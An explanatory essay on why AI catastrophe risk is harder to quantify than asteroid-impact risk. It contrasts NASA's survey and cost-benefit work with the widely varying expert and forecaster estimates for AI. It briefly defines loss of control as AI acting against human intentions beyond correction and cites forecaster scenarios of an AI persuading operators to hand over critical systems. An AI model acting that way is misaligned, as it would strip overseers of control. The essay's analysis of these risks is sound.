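# Why the risk of AI catastrophe is harder to quantify than the risk of asteroid impact

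## What would it take to put a number on a catastrophe?

Asteroid impacts and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) both appear on lists of dangers that could kill a large part of humanity. Space agencies have an estimate of the asteroid danger that specialists broadly accept, and they use it to decide how much to spend on telescopes. NASA's *Study to Determine the Feasibility of Extending the Search for Near-Earth Objects* (2003) estimated that the danger remaining after the search then under way would be about 300 casualties a year worldwide. It weighed that figure against the price of better search systems, $236 million to $397 million.

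AI has no agreed counterpart. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) compares chatbots' answers with those of 1,321 AI researchers. The middle 90% of the researchers' answers ran from 0% to 70%. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) found no consensus on the state of the art in AI risk modeling, and most of the work on catastrophic AI risk that it reviewed describes scenarios without giving them probabilities.

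### The two hazards

A near-Earth object is an asteroid or comet whose orbit brings it into Earth's neighbourhood. Nearly all are asteroids. Astronomers call one potentially hazardous if its orbit passes within 0.05 astronomical units, or 7.5 million km, of Earth's orbit. Anyone with enough observations can check whether an object meets this definition.

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that AI causes mass death or comparable damage. This could happen through misuse, as when someone uses an AI system to help make a biological weapon, or through loss of control, where AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot stop or correct them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term "loss of control" for cases in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. It notes that some experts find such cases implausible,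 while others take them seriously enough to prepare for them. No instrument measures intentions or control the way a telescope measures an orbit, so two careful people can disagree about whether an incident counts as loss of control.

### A probability of what?

The word "catastrophe" covers very different amounts of harm. California's Senate Bill 53, a law on advanced AI, sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) gives several million deaths as an example, and treats existential risk, a threat to humanity's long-term potential, as a subset of catastrophic risk. People in the field also quote a "P(doom)", their personal probability that AI ends in disaster, where doom can mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or the collapse of civilisation (*The AI Risk Spectrum*, 2025).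 The death of everyone alive would be more than a hundred million times as many deaths as 50. One person could therefore give a probability of 20% for harm above California's threshold and another 0.1% for extinction without disagreeing.

Anyone who compares such numbers therefore has to choose a level of severity first. In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) collected 67 numerical claims about 13 kinds of existential hazard. Some claims concerned extinction, some concerned a global catastrophe or a collapse, and some did not specify how bad the event would be.

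Catastrophes remain hard to compare even when every harm is converted into one unit. A world that has lost a billion people may rebuild, but extinction rules that out, so *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats the immediate toll of a catastrophe and its effect on humanity's future as separate questions. It also raises the case of people permanently losing meaningful control over their future through gradual institutional change, with no catastrophe along the way. A count of deaths might not capture that loss at all. Combining economic losses with deaths requires putting a monetary value on a life. Even the asteroid study uses its unit loosely, since its "casualties" from tsunamis are a proxy for damaged property.

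An estimate must also specify the event and the time span. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that the same AI system can look safe or dangerous depending on whether the event is harm from one interaction or harm from any interaction during a year. Suppose each chatbot conversation has a one-in-a-billion chance of leading to serious harm. That risk is negligible for a single conversation, but the probability that at least one of a billion independent conversations leads to serious harm is about 63%.

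### Expected annual deaths

With a frequency and a death toll in hand, the sum is short. When astronomers planned the first large asteroid search in the early 1990s, they reckoned that an object big enough to disrupt the global environment arrives about once in a million years and could kill a billion people or more. Taking a billion as the toll:

1/1,000,000 per year × 1,000,000,000 deaths = 1,000 deaths per year

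Asteroids come in many sizes, so an analyst repeats the multiplication for each size and adds up the results. If f is the yearly frequency of each kind of event and d the deaths it would cause, then

expected annual deaths = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Insurers use a more general version, the compound Poisson process, in which events happen at random times but at a steady average rate, and each causes a loss of random size. The average yearly loss is the average number of events per year times the average loss per event. *Dark Speculation* (2025) uses this model as a deliberately simple way to think about AI disasters.

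In nearly every year the large asteroid kills nobody, and in one year it kills a billion people, so no actual year matches the average of 1,000 deaths. The average is useful to someone dividing a budget because it puts a very rare event on the same scale as floods or road accidents. But it leaves out how the deaths are spread over time. A hazard that kills exactly 1,000 people every year gets the same score, though it could never bring down a civilisation.

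The arithmetic also works with any input. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, gave a personal estimate of over 10% that AI kills all humans within the next decade. Ten per cent of eight billion people, spread over ten years, comes to 80 million expected deaths a year, more than now die annually of all causes. An estimate of 0.1% gives 800,000. Both multiplications are correct, but a government can't use them to decide which estimate to believe. The asteroid figure is credible because of where its f and d came from.

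### Randomness and ignorance

Someone buys a raffle ticket and watches the organiser drop exactly 1,000 tickets into a drum. The chance of winning is 1 in 1,000, and learning more about the raffle before the draw will not change it. A friend finds a ticket for a different raffle on the pavement and also guesses 1 in 1,000, without knowing how many tickets the organiser sold or whether the draw has already happened. A phone call to the organiser could change the friend's estimate to 1 in 20, or to zero.

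Statisticians call the buyer's uncertainty aleatory, meaning that it comes from randomness, and the friend's epistemic, meaning that it comes from a lack of knowledge. *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management* (2026) explains that more data about a random process can sharpen the estimate of the odds, but the variability remains. If the process is unknown, learning more about it can change the estimate by any amount.

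The friend's number is still legitimate. *It's all in your head* (2026) follows the statistician Bruno de Finetti in treating every probability as a degree of belief, which should equal the odds whenever someone knows them. On that view, the friend and the buyer are both stating degrees of belief. A listener should still rely more on the buyer's figure, because only that one is likely to stay the same after the phone call.

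Gravity fixes an asteroid's path, and astronomers who have tracked an object well enough can compute whether it will hit Earth in the next century. The chance in the asteroid figures comes from objects that nobody has found yet, so it reflects ignorance, as it does with AI, rather than randomness. But the ignorance about asteroids is limited. The 2003 team could estimate the number of near-Earth asteroids wider than 1 km at about 1,090, give or take 180, and it had good reason to think that the missing ones resemble those already in the catalogue.

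*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) also traces most of the uncertainty about AI risk to incomplete knowledge, and nobody has set comparable limits on that uncertainty. The paper lists several causes. Historical data are scarce, and outside researchers often cannot examine the models. Even the developers have no full blueprint from which to predict a model's behaviour, because an optimisation procedure produces the model by adjusting billions or trillions of numbers.

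### Three routes to a probability

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, distinguish three ways to persuade a sceptic that a particular probability is right: induction from past cases, deduction from a model, and personal judgement. They focus on what a government could defend in public when its policies burden people who doubt the danger.

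Induction starts from a base rate, which is how often an event has happened in comparable past cases. The set of cases treated as comparable is called the reference class. A car insurer might calculate the accident rate among drivers in the same city, perhaps narrowed by age or type of car. Another insurer might choose a somewhat different class and get a rate that differs by, say, 20%, which is an acceptable difference for the business. Choosing a class always takes some intuition, and Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the problem is one of degree, but they consider human extinction from AI an extreme case. Other writers have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these bears on whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

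Analysts can deduce the probability of an event that has never happened, provided that everyone trusts the model. They usually use a risk model, which is a chain or network of steps from hazard to harm with a probability or quantity attached to each step. Touzet and colleagues stress that a risk model needs both the scenario that links the steps and the estimates for each one. An analyst can then multiply the probabilities along the chain to get the probability of the event.

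Using an explicit model does not guarantee a reliable estimate, however. Beard and colleagues describe two estimates of the risk that laboratory work on influenza would start a global pandemic. Both used the same simple model, a laboratory infection followed by a failure of containment, but their results differed by a factor of more than ten million. With AI, the probabilities of the individual steps are also hard to estimate because, as Bengio and colleagues write, computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that a system will avoid specific harmful behaviours.

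The remaining option is an elicited probability, a number based on a person's judgement rather than on data or a tested model. Hubinger's 10% and nearly every published P(doom) are of this kind. *The AI Risk Spectrum* notes that there is no standard method for arriving at a P(doom), and Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, describes the practice as making up a number. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls the assessment of loss-of-control risk "much more of a predictive pursuit than an empirical science".

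Narayanan and Kapoor object to estimates based on judgement because a forecaster who gives a number without deriving it still needs some inductive or deductive basis for it, but doesn't have to show that basis. The audience must then trust the forecaster's record, and people disagree about whether success on other questions is evidence of accuracy on this one.

One fair defence of the subjective approach is that, as Beard and colleagues describe it, people have to give their reasons, so others can challenge or update the number. A judgement that comes with reasons is more useful than a bare percentage. Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments restricting people's freedom on the basis of these particular estimates, but not in principle to assigning probabilities to unique events. A company or charity risking its own money might reasonably accept a weaker basis for its decisions than a legislature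 should.

### Why asteroids are an exception

Narayanan and Kapoor treat asteroid risk as an exception because scientists can estimate it by combining induction and deduction, even though nobody has observed an asteroid causing a global catastrophe. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts, so they know how impact energy relates to frequency and can extend that relation to larger impacts that nobody has observed. They can then use data from nuclear weapons tests and a few physical assumptions to work out how large an impact would raise enough dust to darken the sky and ruin agriculture worldwide. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this is possible only because an asteroid impact is "a purely physical system", whereas the unknowns in AI concern technological progress and governance.

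That reason is sound but needs unpacking, because being physical is not enough. Supervolcanoes are physical too. Beard and colleagues found that a widely cited estimate of how often they erupt strikes many volcanologists as pessimistic, since the geological record leaves room for interpretation. Asteroids have further advantages that the word "physical" leaves out. Taken separately, these are the ingredients that an estimate for AI would need, or for which it would need a substitute:

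- a base rate, which for asteroids comes from small impacts, old craters and the known orbits;
- a causal model that leads from the size and speed of an object to a number of deaths, and that people will accept even when they dislike the answer;
- a countable population of hazards, so that a search can estimate what share of them it has found;
- a common scale of severity, so that a flattened city and a global famine can enter the same sum;
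- a hazard that ignores its observers. An asteroid keeps to its orbit whatever anyone publishes about it. Beard and colleagues point out that for many other threats the assessment can change the risk, because people who take a danger seriously may do more to reduce it;
- countermeasures of measurable effect. The 2003 team simulated what each candidate telescope would find, weather and moonlight included, and could therefore estimate how much risk a given sum of money would remove.

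## How did the asteroid risk become a survey target and a budget?

In 1992 the astronomer David Morrison and a NASA workshop proposed the Spaceguard Survey, an international search meant to find 90% of the Earth-crossing asteroids wider than 1 km within 25 years. They chose that size because worldwide catastrophes made up most of the expected deaths. According to NASA's 2003 study, the workshop judged that a smaller object could devastate a region but would be unlikely to cause a worldwide catastrophe. Astronomers can also check progress toward this target by comparing the number of asteroids in a catalogue with the estimated total, whereas they can't observe an average of 1,000 expected deaths a year.

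The House science committee had asked for the workshop, together with another on intercepting asteroids, and it held a hearing on both in March 1993. At its request, NASA then set up a further study under the geologist Gene Shoemaker, who in 1995 proposed finding 60–70% of the large objects within ten years and 90% within fifteen. In July 1994, between the hearing and his proposal, fragments of a comet that Shoemaker had helped to discover struck Jupiter and left dark scars that amateurs could see through small telescopes. The impacts probably strengthened support for a survey, but the committee had been interested since at least 1992. Carl Pilcher, NASA's science director for solar system exploration, did not mention Jupiter when he told a House subcommittee in May 1998 that the agency would find 90% of objects over 1 km within ten years.

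Pilcher referred to "much recent discussion" of the threat. That March, astronomers had announced that the asteroid 1997 XF11 might conceivably hit Earth in 2028, and had withdrawn the warning a day later. The film *Deep Impact* had opened two weeks before the hearing.

He also explained in his testimony why the search had gone slowly. Asteroid projects had competed for NASA money mainly on scientific merit, with little weight given to the deaths they might prevent, and had received $1 million to $1.5 million a year. In 1997 astronomers found new objects at barely 10% of the rate the goal required. NASA committed more than $3 million in 1998, much of it for better detectors, electronics and software.

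### Estimating how many are missing

Completeness is the share of the estimated population that astronomers have found and catalogued. They know how many objects are in the catalogue, but they have to infer the total. One way is to check what share of the objects a telescope detects are already catalogued. If a survey detects 100 asteroids in a month, of which 80 are in the catalogue and 20 are new, the catalogue holds about 80% of the population. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking the fish in one catch and seeing what share of a second catch is marked.

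This works only if the unknown asteroids are as easy to see as the known ones, and they usually aren't. If a catalogue contains 450 of 500 bright asteroids and 50 of 500 dark ones, its true completeness is 50%. A telescope that detects 20% of the bright asteroids and 2% of the dark ones in a month will find 100 bright asteroids, 90 of them known, and 10 dark ones, one of them known. Because 91 of those 110 asteroids are already in the catalogue, it would appear to be 83% complete.

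Astronomers correct for this by simulating the survey. The 2003 team built an artificial population of asteroids, each with an orbit, a size and a reflectivity, and simulated which ones a telescope would detect. They compared the number, speeds and brightnesses of these detections with those of the real discoveries by LINEAR, the most productive search of the time. Once analysts trust such a simulator, they can use it to weight real detections. If the simulated survey detects only one in ten dark asteroids on hard-to-observe orbits, they count each real detection of that kind as ten asteroids.

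Asteroids' sizes are also uncertain, because optical telescopes measure brightness rather than width. If one asteroid reflects 5% of the sunlight that hits it and another reflects 20%, the darker one must be twice as wide to look equally bright at the same distance. Counts of objects "over 140 metres" therefore depend on assumptions about how dark asteroids are.

The estimated totals have changed as a result. NASA's *Near-Earth Object Survey and Deflection Analysis of Alternatives* (2007) reports that astronomers had found 701 near-Earth objects wider than 1 km by December 2006. At the time, NASA estimated that there were 1,100, which made the catalogue 64% complete. *Update to Determine the Feasibility of Enhancing the Search and Characterization* (Stokes, Barbee and colleagues, 2017) reports that a second expert team put the total at about 934, which would have made the same catalogue 75%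 complete. The estimate for objects over 140 m fell much further, from roughly 100,000 in the 2007 report to about 25,000 in 2017. The 2007 report gave its estimates a margin of a factor of two or three. A country can therefore come closer to its target when the estimated total falls, even if it finds no new asteroids. Still, astronomers have a method for discovering that a total is wrong, and the estimates have improved as the catalogue has grown.

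### Why a catalogue lowers the risk

The 2003 team counted each asteroid discovery as a reduction in risk because accurately measuring an asteroid's orbit reduces the uncertainty behind the risk figure, even though it doesn't change the orbit. Suppose there are 1,000 asteroids of a given size, all untracked, with a combined expected toll of 100 deaths a year. If astronomers then track 900 of them and establish that none will hit Earth in the next century, the residual risk, meaning the risk from the asteroids not yet found, falls to about 10 deaths a year.

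If one of the 900 turns out to be on a collision course, astronomers would probably have decades of notice, and engineers could try to push it aside. The 2003 team had to assume that this would work. In 2022 NASA crashed its DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, an asteroid 151 m wide that circles a larger one, and shortened its orbit by around 33 minutes. *Newsletter December 2026* (2026), from the European Space Agency, describes how the European probe Hera reached the pair in November 2026 and photographed a crater across the full width of Dimorphos. The DART test supports the 2003 team's assumption, though one success against one small asteroid doesn't prove that every threatening object could be deflected.

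A search can also catch an undiscovered asteroid days or months before it hits. That is too late for deflection but may allow an evacuation, which saves people and leaves buildings to their fate. NASA's team therefore used separate formulas for the two benefits in each size class:

yearly benefit of cataloguing = C × (people + property)

yearly benefit of warning = W × (1 − C) × people

Here C is the completeness, W is the chance that the survey spots an incoming object in time, and "people" and "property" are the expected yearly losses in dollars. The benefit of warning shrinks as the catalogue fills up and ends when the telescope closes. The benefit of cataloguing continues because the orbits remain known.

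### Following a single asteroid

A newly found asteroid's orbit is uncertain at first because it has been observed only a few times. Computers fit many slightly different orbits to those observations and project each one forward under the gravity of the Sun and planets. The impact probability is the share of these orbits that hit Earth, weighted by how well each one fits the observations.

Suppose, for simplicity, that the asteroid's possible positions on the day of a close approach form a line 1,000,000 km long, all equally likely, and that Earth sits on the line. Earth is about 12,700 km wide, so the probability of impact is about 1.3%. If new observations halve the line and Earth is still on it, the probability doubles to about 2.5%, although the asteroid has not changed course. Further observations will usually shrink the line until it no longer includes Earth, and the probability then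 drops to zero.

The asteroid 2024 YR4 followed this pattern. A NASA-funded telescope in Chile detected it on 27 December 2024, and the estimated chance that it would hit Earth in December 2032 rose past 1%. At that level NASA must notify other US agencies, and an international warning network informs the United Nations. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA’s Asteroid-Hunting Telescope on Track for 2027 Launch* (2025) reports that this was the first real use of those procedures. The estimate peaked at about 3.1% in February 2025 before more observations brought it close to zero. In May 2025 Nicky Fox, NASA's head of science, told Congress that the asteroid still had about a 1% chance of hitting the Moon.

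Astronomers rank such cases on the Palermo scale, which compares the risk from one object with the background risk from all objects of at least the same impact energy over the same period:

Palermo rating = log₁₀ [ p / (f × T) ], where f = 0.03 × E^(−0.8)

In this formula p is the impact probability, T is the years until the possible impact, E is the energy in megatons of TNT, and f is the yearly frequency of impacts at least that energetic. A rating of 0 means the object is as dangerous as the background, and −2 means it is a hundredth as dangerous. At 2024 YR4's peak, p was 0.031 and T was about 7.8. If E is 8 megatons, a reasonable figure for a stony body about 60 m wide, then f is 0.0057 a year and the background chance over 7.8 years is 0.044. Dividing 0.031 by 0.044 gives 0.7, so the rating was about −0.15.

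Even here, the result depends on a modelling choice about how often asteroids strike. The 2003 team expected an asteroid big enough to get through the atmosphere, between 50 and 100 m wide, to strike about once in a thousand years. Using that frequency instead of the formula's would raise the rating of 2024 YR4 to about +0.6. The ratings are more dependable for comparing asteroids with one another than for comparing them with the background risk. ESA's risk list held 2,221 objects at the start of December 2026, and the two that stood out in the preceding month had ratings around −3.5, or about one three-thousandth of the background risk.

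### The cost-benefit case of 2003

In August 2002, after good progress toward the 1 km goal, NASA asked a Science Definition Team of astronomers and engineers whether to search for smaller objects. The team compared LINEAR with 28 other systems, on the ground and in space.

To express deaths in dollars, the team used the value of a statistical life (VSL), the amount assigned to avoiding one expected death. Economists derive it from what people pay for small reductions in risk. The team scaled the American figure of $6.96 million by the ratio of world to American incomes and got a global VSL of $1.6 million, give or take $1.1 million. For property, they added $98,000 per person affected, equal to twenty years of world economic output per person.

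The team aimed to cut the residual risk from about 300 casualties a year to under 30. In rough form, the yearly benefit would be:

270 casualties avoided × ($1.6 million + $0.098 million) = about $458 million a year

The systems that could do this within 20 years cost between $236 million and $397 million, including a decade or more of operation. One year of benefit from the finished catalogue would thus exceed the cost of the whole search. If a life is valued at only $0.5 million, the bottom of the team's range, the yearly benefit is about $161 million, which would still cover the cost of the most expensive system in two and a half years.

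NASA's team also found that every system would break even in its first year of operation under its nominal, or middle, estimate of the hazard and under its high one. Under the low estimate, a few would take a year or two longer. In the team's worked example, a one-metre telescope in Hawaii under the low estimate, warning contributed $81.0 million in the first year and cataloguing only $17.2 million, because a catalogue takes longer than that to fill. By the tenth year cataloguing contributed more, at $69.5 million against $43.5 million for warning. The quick break-even therefore relied on the optimistic assumption that governments would move people out of the way in time. Without any credit for warning, the same telescope would still have covered its costs in the second year.

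A high return on the whole project does not justify every extra dollar spent on it. The cheapest new telescope in the study had a far better ratio of benefit to cost than the ones that could reach the target. Multiplying each system's cost by the team's rate of return gives the totals for the nominal hazard:

| System | Cost | Benefit after 10 years | Benefit after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 1 m telescope in Hawaii | $32 million | $4.1 billion | $7.4 billion |
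| Three 4 m telescopes, in Hawaii and Chile | $234 million | $4.5 billion | $8.9 billion |
| One 1 m space telescope in a Venus-like orbit | $328 million | $4.4 billion | $9.0 billion |

The space telescope cost $296 million more than the small telescope in Hawaii. Its benefits were greater by only about $217 million over ten years, but by about $1.6 billion over twenty. A government planning ten years ahead could reasonably have chosen the small telescope, while one planning twenty years ahead had good reason to pay for the space telescope. In its spreadsheet, the team adjusted for inflation but did not otherwise discount the future. This favours projects whose benefits come later, but the space telescope's twenty-year advantage is large enough to remain at ordinary discount rates.

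### Why 140 metres?

The team first decided that a realistic goal was to remove 90% of the risk from objects smaller than 1 km. They then used their estimates of the risk from asteroids of each size to work out how small an object the search would have to find. The 90% was a judgement carried over from the earlier goal.

For each diameter, the team calculated how much a survey would reduce the sub-kilometre risk if it found 90% of potentially hazardous objects above that size. The reduction reached 90% at 140 m. Smaller asteroids are far more numerous, but the atmosphere offers some protection against them. A rocky body about 50 m wide is near the lower limit for a damaging air blast, whereas one of 140 m or more would probably get through the atmosphere and make a crater. In the nominal model, objects wider than 110 m accounted for 93% of the sub-kilometre hazard. A telescope able to complete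 the catalogue down to 140 m would also find about half of the hazardous objects down to 50 m.

The team had low, nominal and high models of the hazard, and the target was nearly the same in all three because it depends on how the risk is distributed among sizes, not on the total. Suppose that small, medium and large objects cause 10, 40 and 50 expected deaths a year. If a more pessimistic analyst doubles all three figures, the total doubles, but the small objects still account for 10% of it, so the analyst would look for the same asteroids. The target would shift only if the relative danger of different sizes changed, for example if new evidence showed that small air blasts kill many more people than expected.

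The 2003 team attributed 53% of the residual risk to tsunamis. By 2017, better modelling had reduced that share to about 1%, and Stokes and colleagues attributed about 95% of the residual risk to the global effects of large impacts. They still found that a catalogue 90% complete above 140 m would deal with 90% of the risk from sub-kilometre objects.

The 2017 team expected a new search to reduce the residual risk from about 180 casualties a year to fewer than 80. Regional damage from smaller impacts accounted for only about 5% of the 180, or nine casualties, so most of the reduction had to come from finding large asteroids that earlier surveys had missed. The 140 m search was still worthwhile, but its main benefit was now that a telescope good enough to find small asteroids would also find the remaining large ones.

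### A legal target without a telescope

Congress adopted the 140 m figure in the George E. Brown, Jr. Near-Earth Object Survey Act, which President Bush signed on 30 December 2005. The Act gave NASA 15 years to find, track and characterise 90% of near-Earth objects at least 140 m wide. This was a considerably larger task than the one in the cost-benefit study, because the 2003 team had recommended searching only for potentially hazardous objects, which make up roughly a fifth of near-Earth objects.

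The Act did not provide a telescope. When NASA reported to Congress in March 2007, as the Act required, it asked to narrow the goal to potentially hazardous objects. NASA calculated that it would find 83% of them by the end of 2020 with a share of observing time on two ground-based observatories planned by other agencies, and 90% if it added one dedicated instrument. But it wrote that it could not begin a new programme "due to current budget constraints", and recommended continuing the existing search with a budget of $4.1 million a year.

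Some astronomers thought NASA had overstated the difficulty of the search. In comments on the report, the planetary scientist Clark Chapman wrote that experts in survey techniques considered its analysis of detection obsolete and believed that a 15-year search starting in 2008 could reach 90% for about $150 million. Later cost estimates were higher. The 2003 team had priced a half-metre telescope in a Venus-like orbit at $308 million. For an infrared telescope of the same width, the National Research Council's *Defending Planet Earth* (2010) gives estimates of $600 million to $650 million from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and $550 million to $1.8 billion from an outside assessor. In 2017 Stokes and colleagues put the systems that could meet the goal at $750 million to $2 billion. They also concluded that meeting it would require a telescope in space, whereas the 2003 team had thought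 that three large ground-based telescopes could finish in 15 years.

The survey's benefits still exceeded its costs. The 2017 team valued the residual risk at about $757 million a year. If that value falls in proportion to casualties, cutting casualties from 180 to 80 is worth about $420 million a year, and a completed survey would repay its cost in roughly two to five years. That is slower than the payback projected in 2003, but faster than most public projects achieve.

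The deadline passed at the end of 2020 with less than half of the objects catalogued. SpacePolicyOnline reported in May 2025 that 44% of those larger than 140 m had been found, or about 11,000 of an estimated 25,000. The Planetary Society's *NEO Surveyor, protecting Earth from dangerous asteroids* puts the share at 43% and estimates that reaching 90% at the current rate would take another 30 years. Astronomers are still finding objects of all sizes quickly. ESA counted 43,227 known near-Earth asteroids at the start of December 2026, including most of the 2,698 near-Earth objects discovered since January, though discoveries were running a few hundred behind the previous year. Most of these objects are smaller than 140 m, so the totals are a poor measure of progress towards the legal target.

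NASA is developing NEO Surveyor, an infrared space telescope half a metre wide, to meet the survey target. Dark asteroids absorb most of the sunlight that reaches them and give it off as heat, so an infrared telescope can see many that optical surveys miss. NEO Surveyor will operate 1.5 million km from Earth in the direction of the Sun, where it can also search regions that the Sun's glare makes hard to observe from the ground. According to the Planetary Society, the mission's first aim is to find two-thirds of the potentially hazardous asteroids over 140 m in five years. Amy Mainzer, who leads the project, told Congress that it could reach the 90% target within 10 to 12 years.

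In 2022 NASA committed to a development cost of $1.2 billion and a launch by June 2028. The team is aiming for an earlier date, and NASA has hired SpaceX to launch the telescope no earlier than September 2027, for about $100 million. The spacecraft's sunshade was ready in October 2026, according to NASA (2026). The project's own estimates in January 2026 suggested that development would cost less than planned, but GAO (2026), Congress's auditor, will not report an underrun until NASA completes the paperwork. If everything goes to plan, the search will reach the target between 2037 and 2040, at least 17 years late.

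Funding for asteroid searches and planetary defence has grown greatly since the 1990s. NASA's yearly budget for near-Earth objects rose from about $4 million in 2009 to $40 million in 2014, before the main spending on DART and NEO Surveyor. This funding is still vulnerable to disputes over NASA's overall budget. The White House proposed cancelling 19 of NASA's 36 major projects in its fiscal 2026 request, and although Congress kept funding broadly stable, the 2027 request would again cut the agency's budget by more than 20%, according to GAO's *NASA* (2026).

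The 2003 study identified money, rather than technology, as the limit on the search. The 24 years between the study and the planned launch have more to do with who pays and who benefits than with any flaw in the study's case, which nobody had refuted. The study counted lives saved anywhere in the world, but a single American agency with other missions to fund had to pay for the search. The search would have been worth funding even for the American lives alone. Americans were a little under 5% of the world's population, so they accounted for about 14 of the 300 expected casualties. At the American VSL, a 90% reduction was worth roughly $86 million a year to the United States, and the finished catalogue would have repaid the country in three to five years.

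But these are statistical lives, and a delay produces no identifiable victims unless an asteroid hits. If NASA had completed a search by 2020 that cut the residual risk by 100 casualties a year, the world would have avoided up to about 1,700 expected casualties by 2037. The actual number will very likely be zero, in which case no official will have to answer for the delay.

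## What probabilities have been given for an AI catastrophe?

NASA's analysts derived their casualty figures from craters, telescope records and simulations. Comparable figures for AI have mostly come from asking people for their estimates.

The Forecasting Research Institute made the most elaborate attempt to estimate the risk in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes 169 participants, who were either experts on particular dangers or "superforecasters" with a record of accurate short-term predictions. They wrote out their reasons, argued for months and could earn money by persuading one another.

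The median AI expert gave a 3% probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Individual answers differed far more than these medians. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the middle half of the AI experts' answers ran from 0.25% to 12%, while three-quarters of the superforecasters gave 1% or less. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal shows that AI experts' answers for extinction within about five years ran from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10.

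The organisers reported that "few minds were changed", even among the most active participants. Narayanan and Kapoor think the participants' written reasons explain why. Hardly anyone used a quantitative model for what would happen once powerful AI existed. Participants speculated that an AI might persuade its operators to hand over critical systems, cool the planet because computers run faster in the cold, or look for resources in space and leave people alone. After months of discussion, they had more scenarios but little evidence for choosing between them.

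In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran another study, with 22 people chosen because they disagreed about AI risk. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* gives the "concerned" group's estimate of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 as 20%, and the "skeptical" group's as 0.12%. The two groups worked together to find the source of the gap and traced much of it to differences in worldview that went well beyond AI. The study shows that informed people's estimates can differ more than a hundredfold, but it can't establish how much they usually differ because the participants were chosen for their disagreement.

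### Surveys of AI researchers

The research group AI Impacts asks many more people but gives them less time to think. According to its *FAQ*, it surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In one of its 2023 questions, it asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median of the 1,321 answers was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The question didn't specify a date by which this would happen, so a researcher worried about the year 2500 could give the same answer as one worried about 2030.

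Critics of the survey suspect non-response bias, since researchers who worry about AI may be more willing to answer questions about it. AI Impacts replies that people underrate the survey because they misunderstand its methods. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) shows how much the choice of respondents can matter. The organisers of a Harvard event on AI risk asked their audience nearly the same question before the event began and got a mean of 50.5%. They attribute the difference from the survey mainly to who attended, but they had also changed the wording slightly, had people choose from ranges instead of writing in a number, and asked more than two years later, when AI was far more capable.

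*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* reports that 241 language models gave a median answer of 10% to the AI Impacts question. In their explanations, 18% of the answers referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. A language model asked for a second opinion on the surveys is therefore probably repeating them.

### The panels of 2025 and 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a standing panel, which *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes as a monthly survey of experts in computer science, economics and technology, alongside the general public. Superforecasters take part too. In May and June 2026 the institute asked about a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. It asked for separate forecasts for two possible worlds. In the slow one, AI is still only a capable assistant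 in 2030. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's answers:

| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Someone who thought the two worlds equally likely, and ignored everything in between, would put the risk by 2100 at about 6%, while someone sure of rapid progress would put it at 10%. People can agree on how dangerous each kind of AI would be and still give different overall estimates because they disagree about how fast the technology will advance.

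The same panel considered a much smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050, the median superforecaster 70%, and the public 35%. Forecasters most often expected it to come from cyberattacks or errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. The superforecasters were slightly more pessimistic than the experts here, so their low numbers for extinction don't come from a general belief that AI is harmless.

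Another group's figures look far more alarming. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer in several rounds and can revise their views after seeing the group's. In it, 272 experts judged 24 kinds of AI risk in late 2025. They put the probability of catastrophic outcomes by 2030 above 10% for 18 of the 24, assuming organisations carried on as usual.

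If those 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years would be over 85%. The risks overlap, so the implied chance is lower, but it is high mainly because catastrophe was defined broadly. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* included a million deaths, $100 billion in damage, or harms such as the collapse of privacy or democratic norms in its definition, so an expert could expect several catastrophes without expecting anyone to die.

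Some researchers now estimate narrower risks over a fixed period. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a study in which 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters estimated the risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. They also estimated how that risk would change if language models passed particular tests, and the experts expected it to rise substantially. Anyone can at least check whether a model has met that condition.

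### What public figures say

In September 2026, several researchers at AI companies publicly gave alarming estimates, and journalists collected older ones for comparison. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* lists estimates of 99.99% from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy, around 20% from Elon Musk, and 10% to 25% for a catastrophic outcome from Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, gave no number but called doom "a lot less likely" than a nuclear holocaust.

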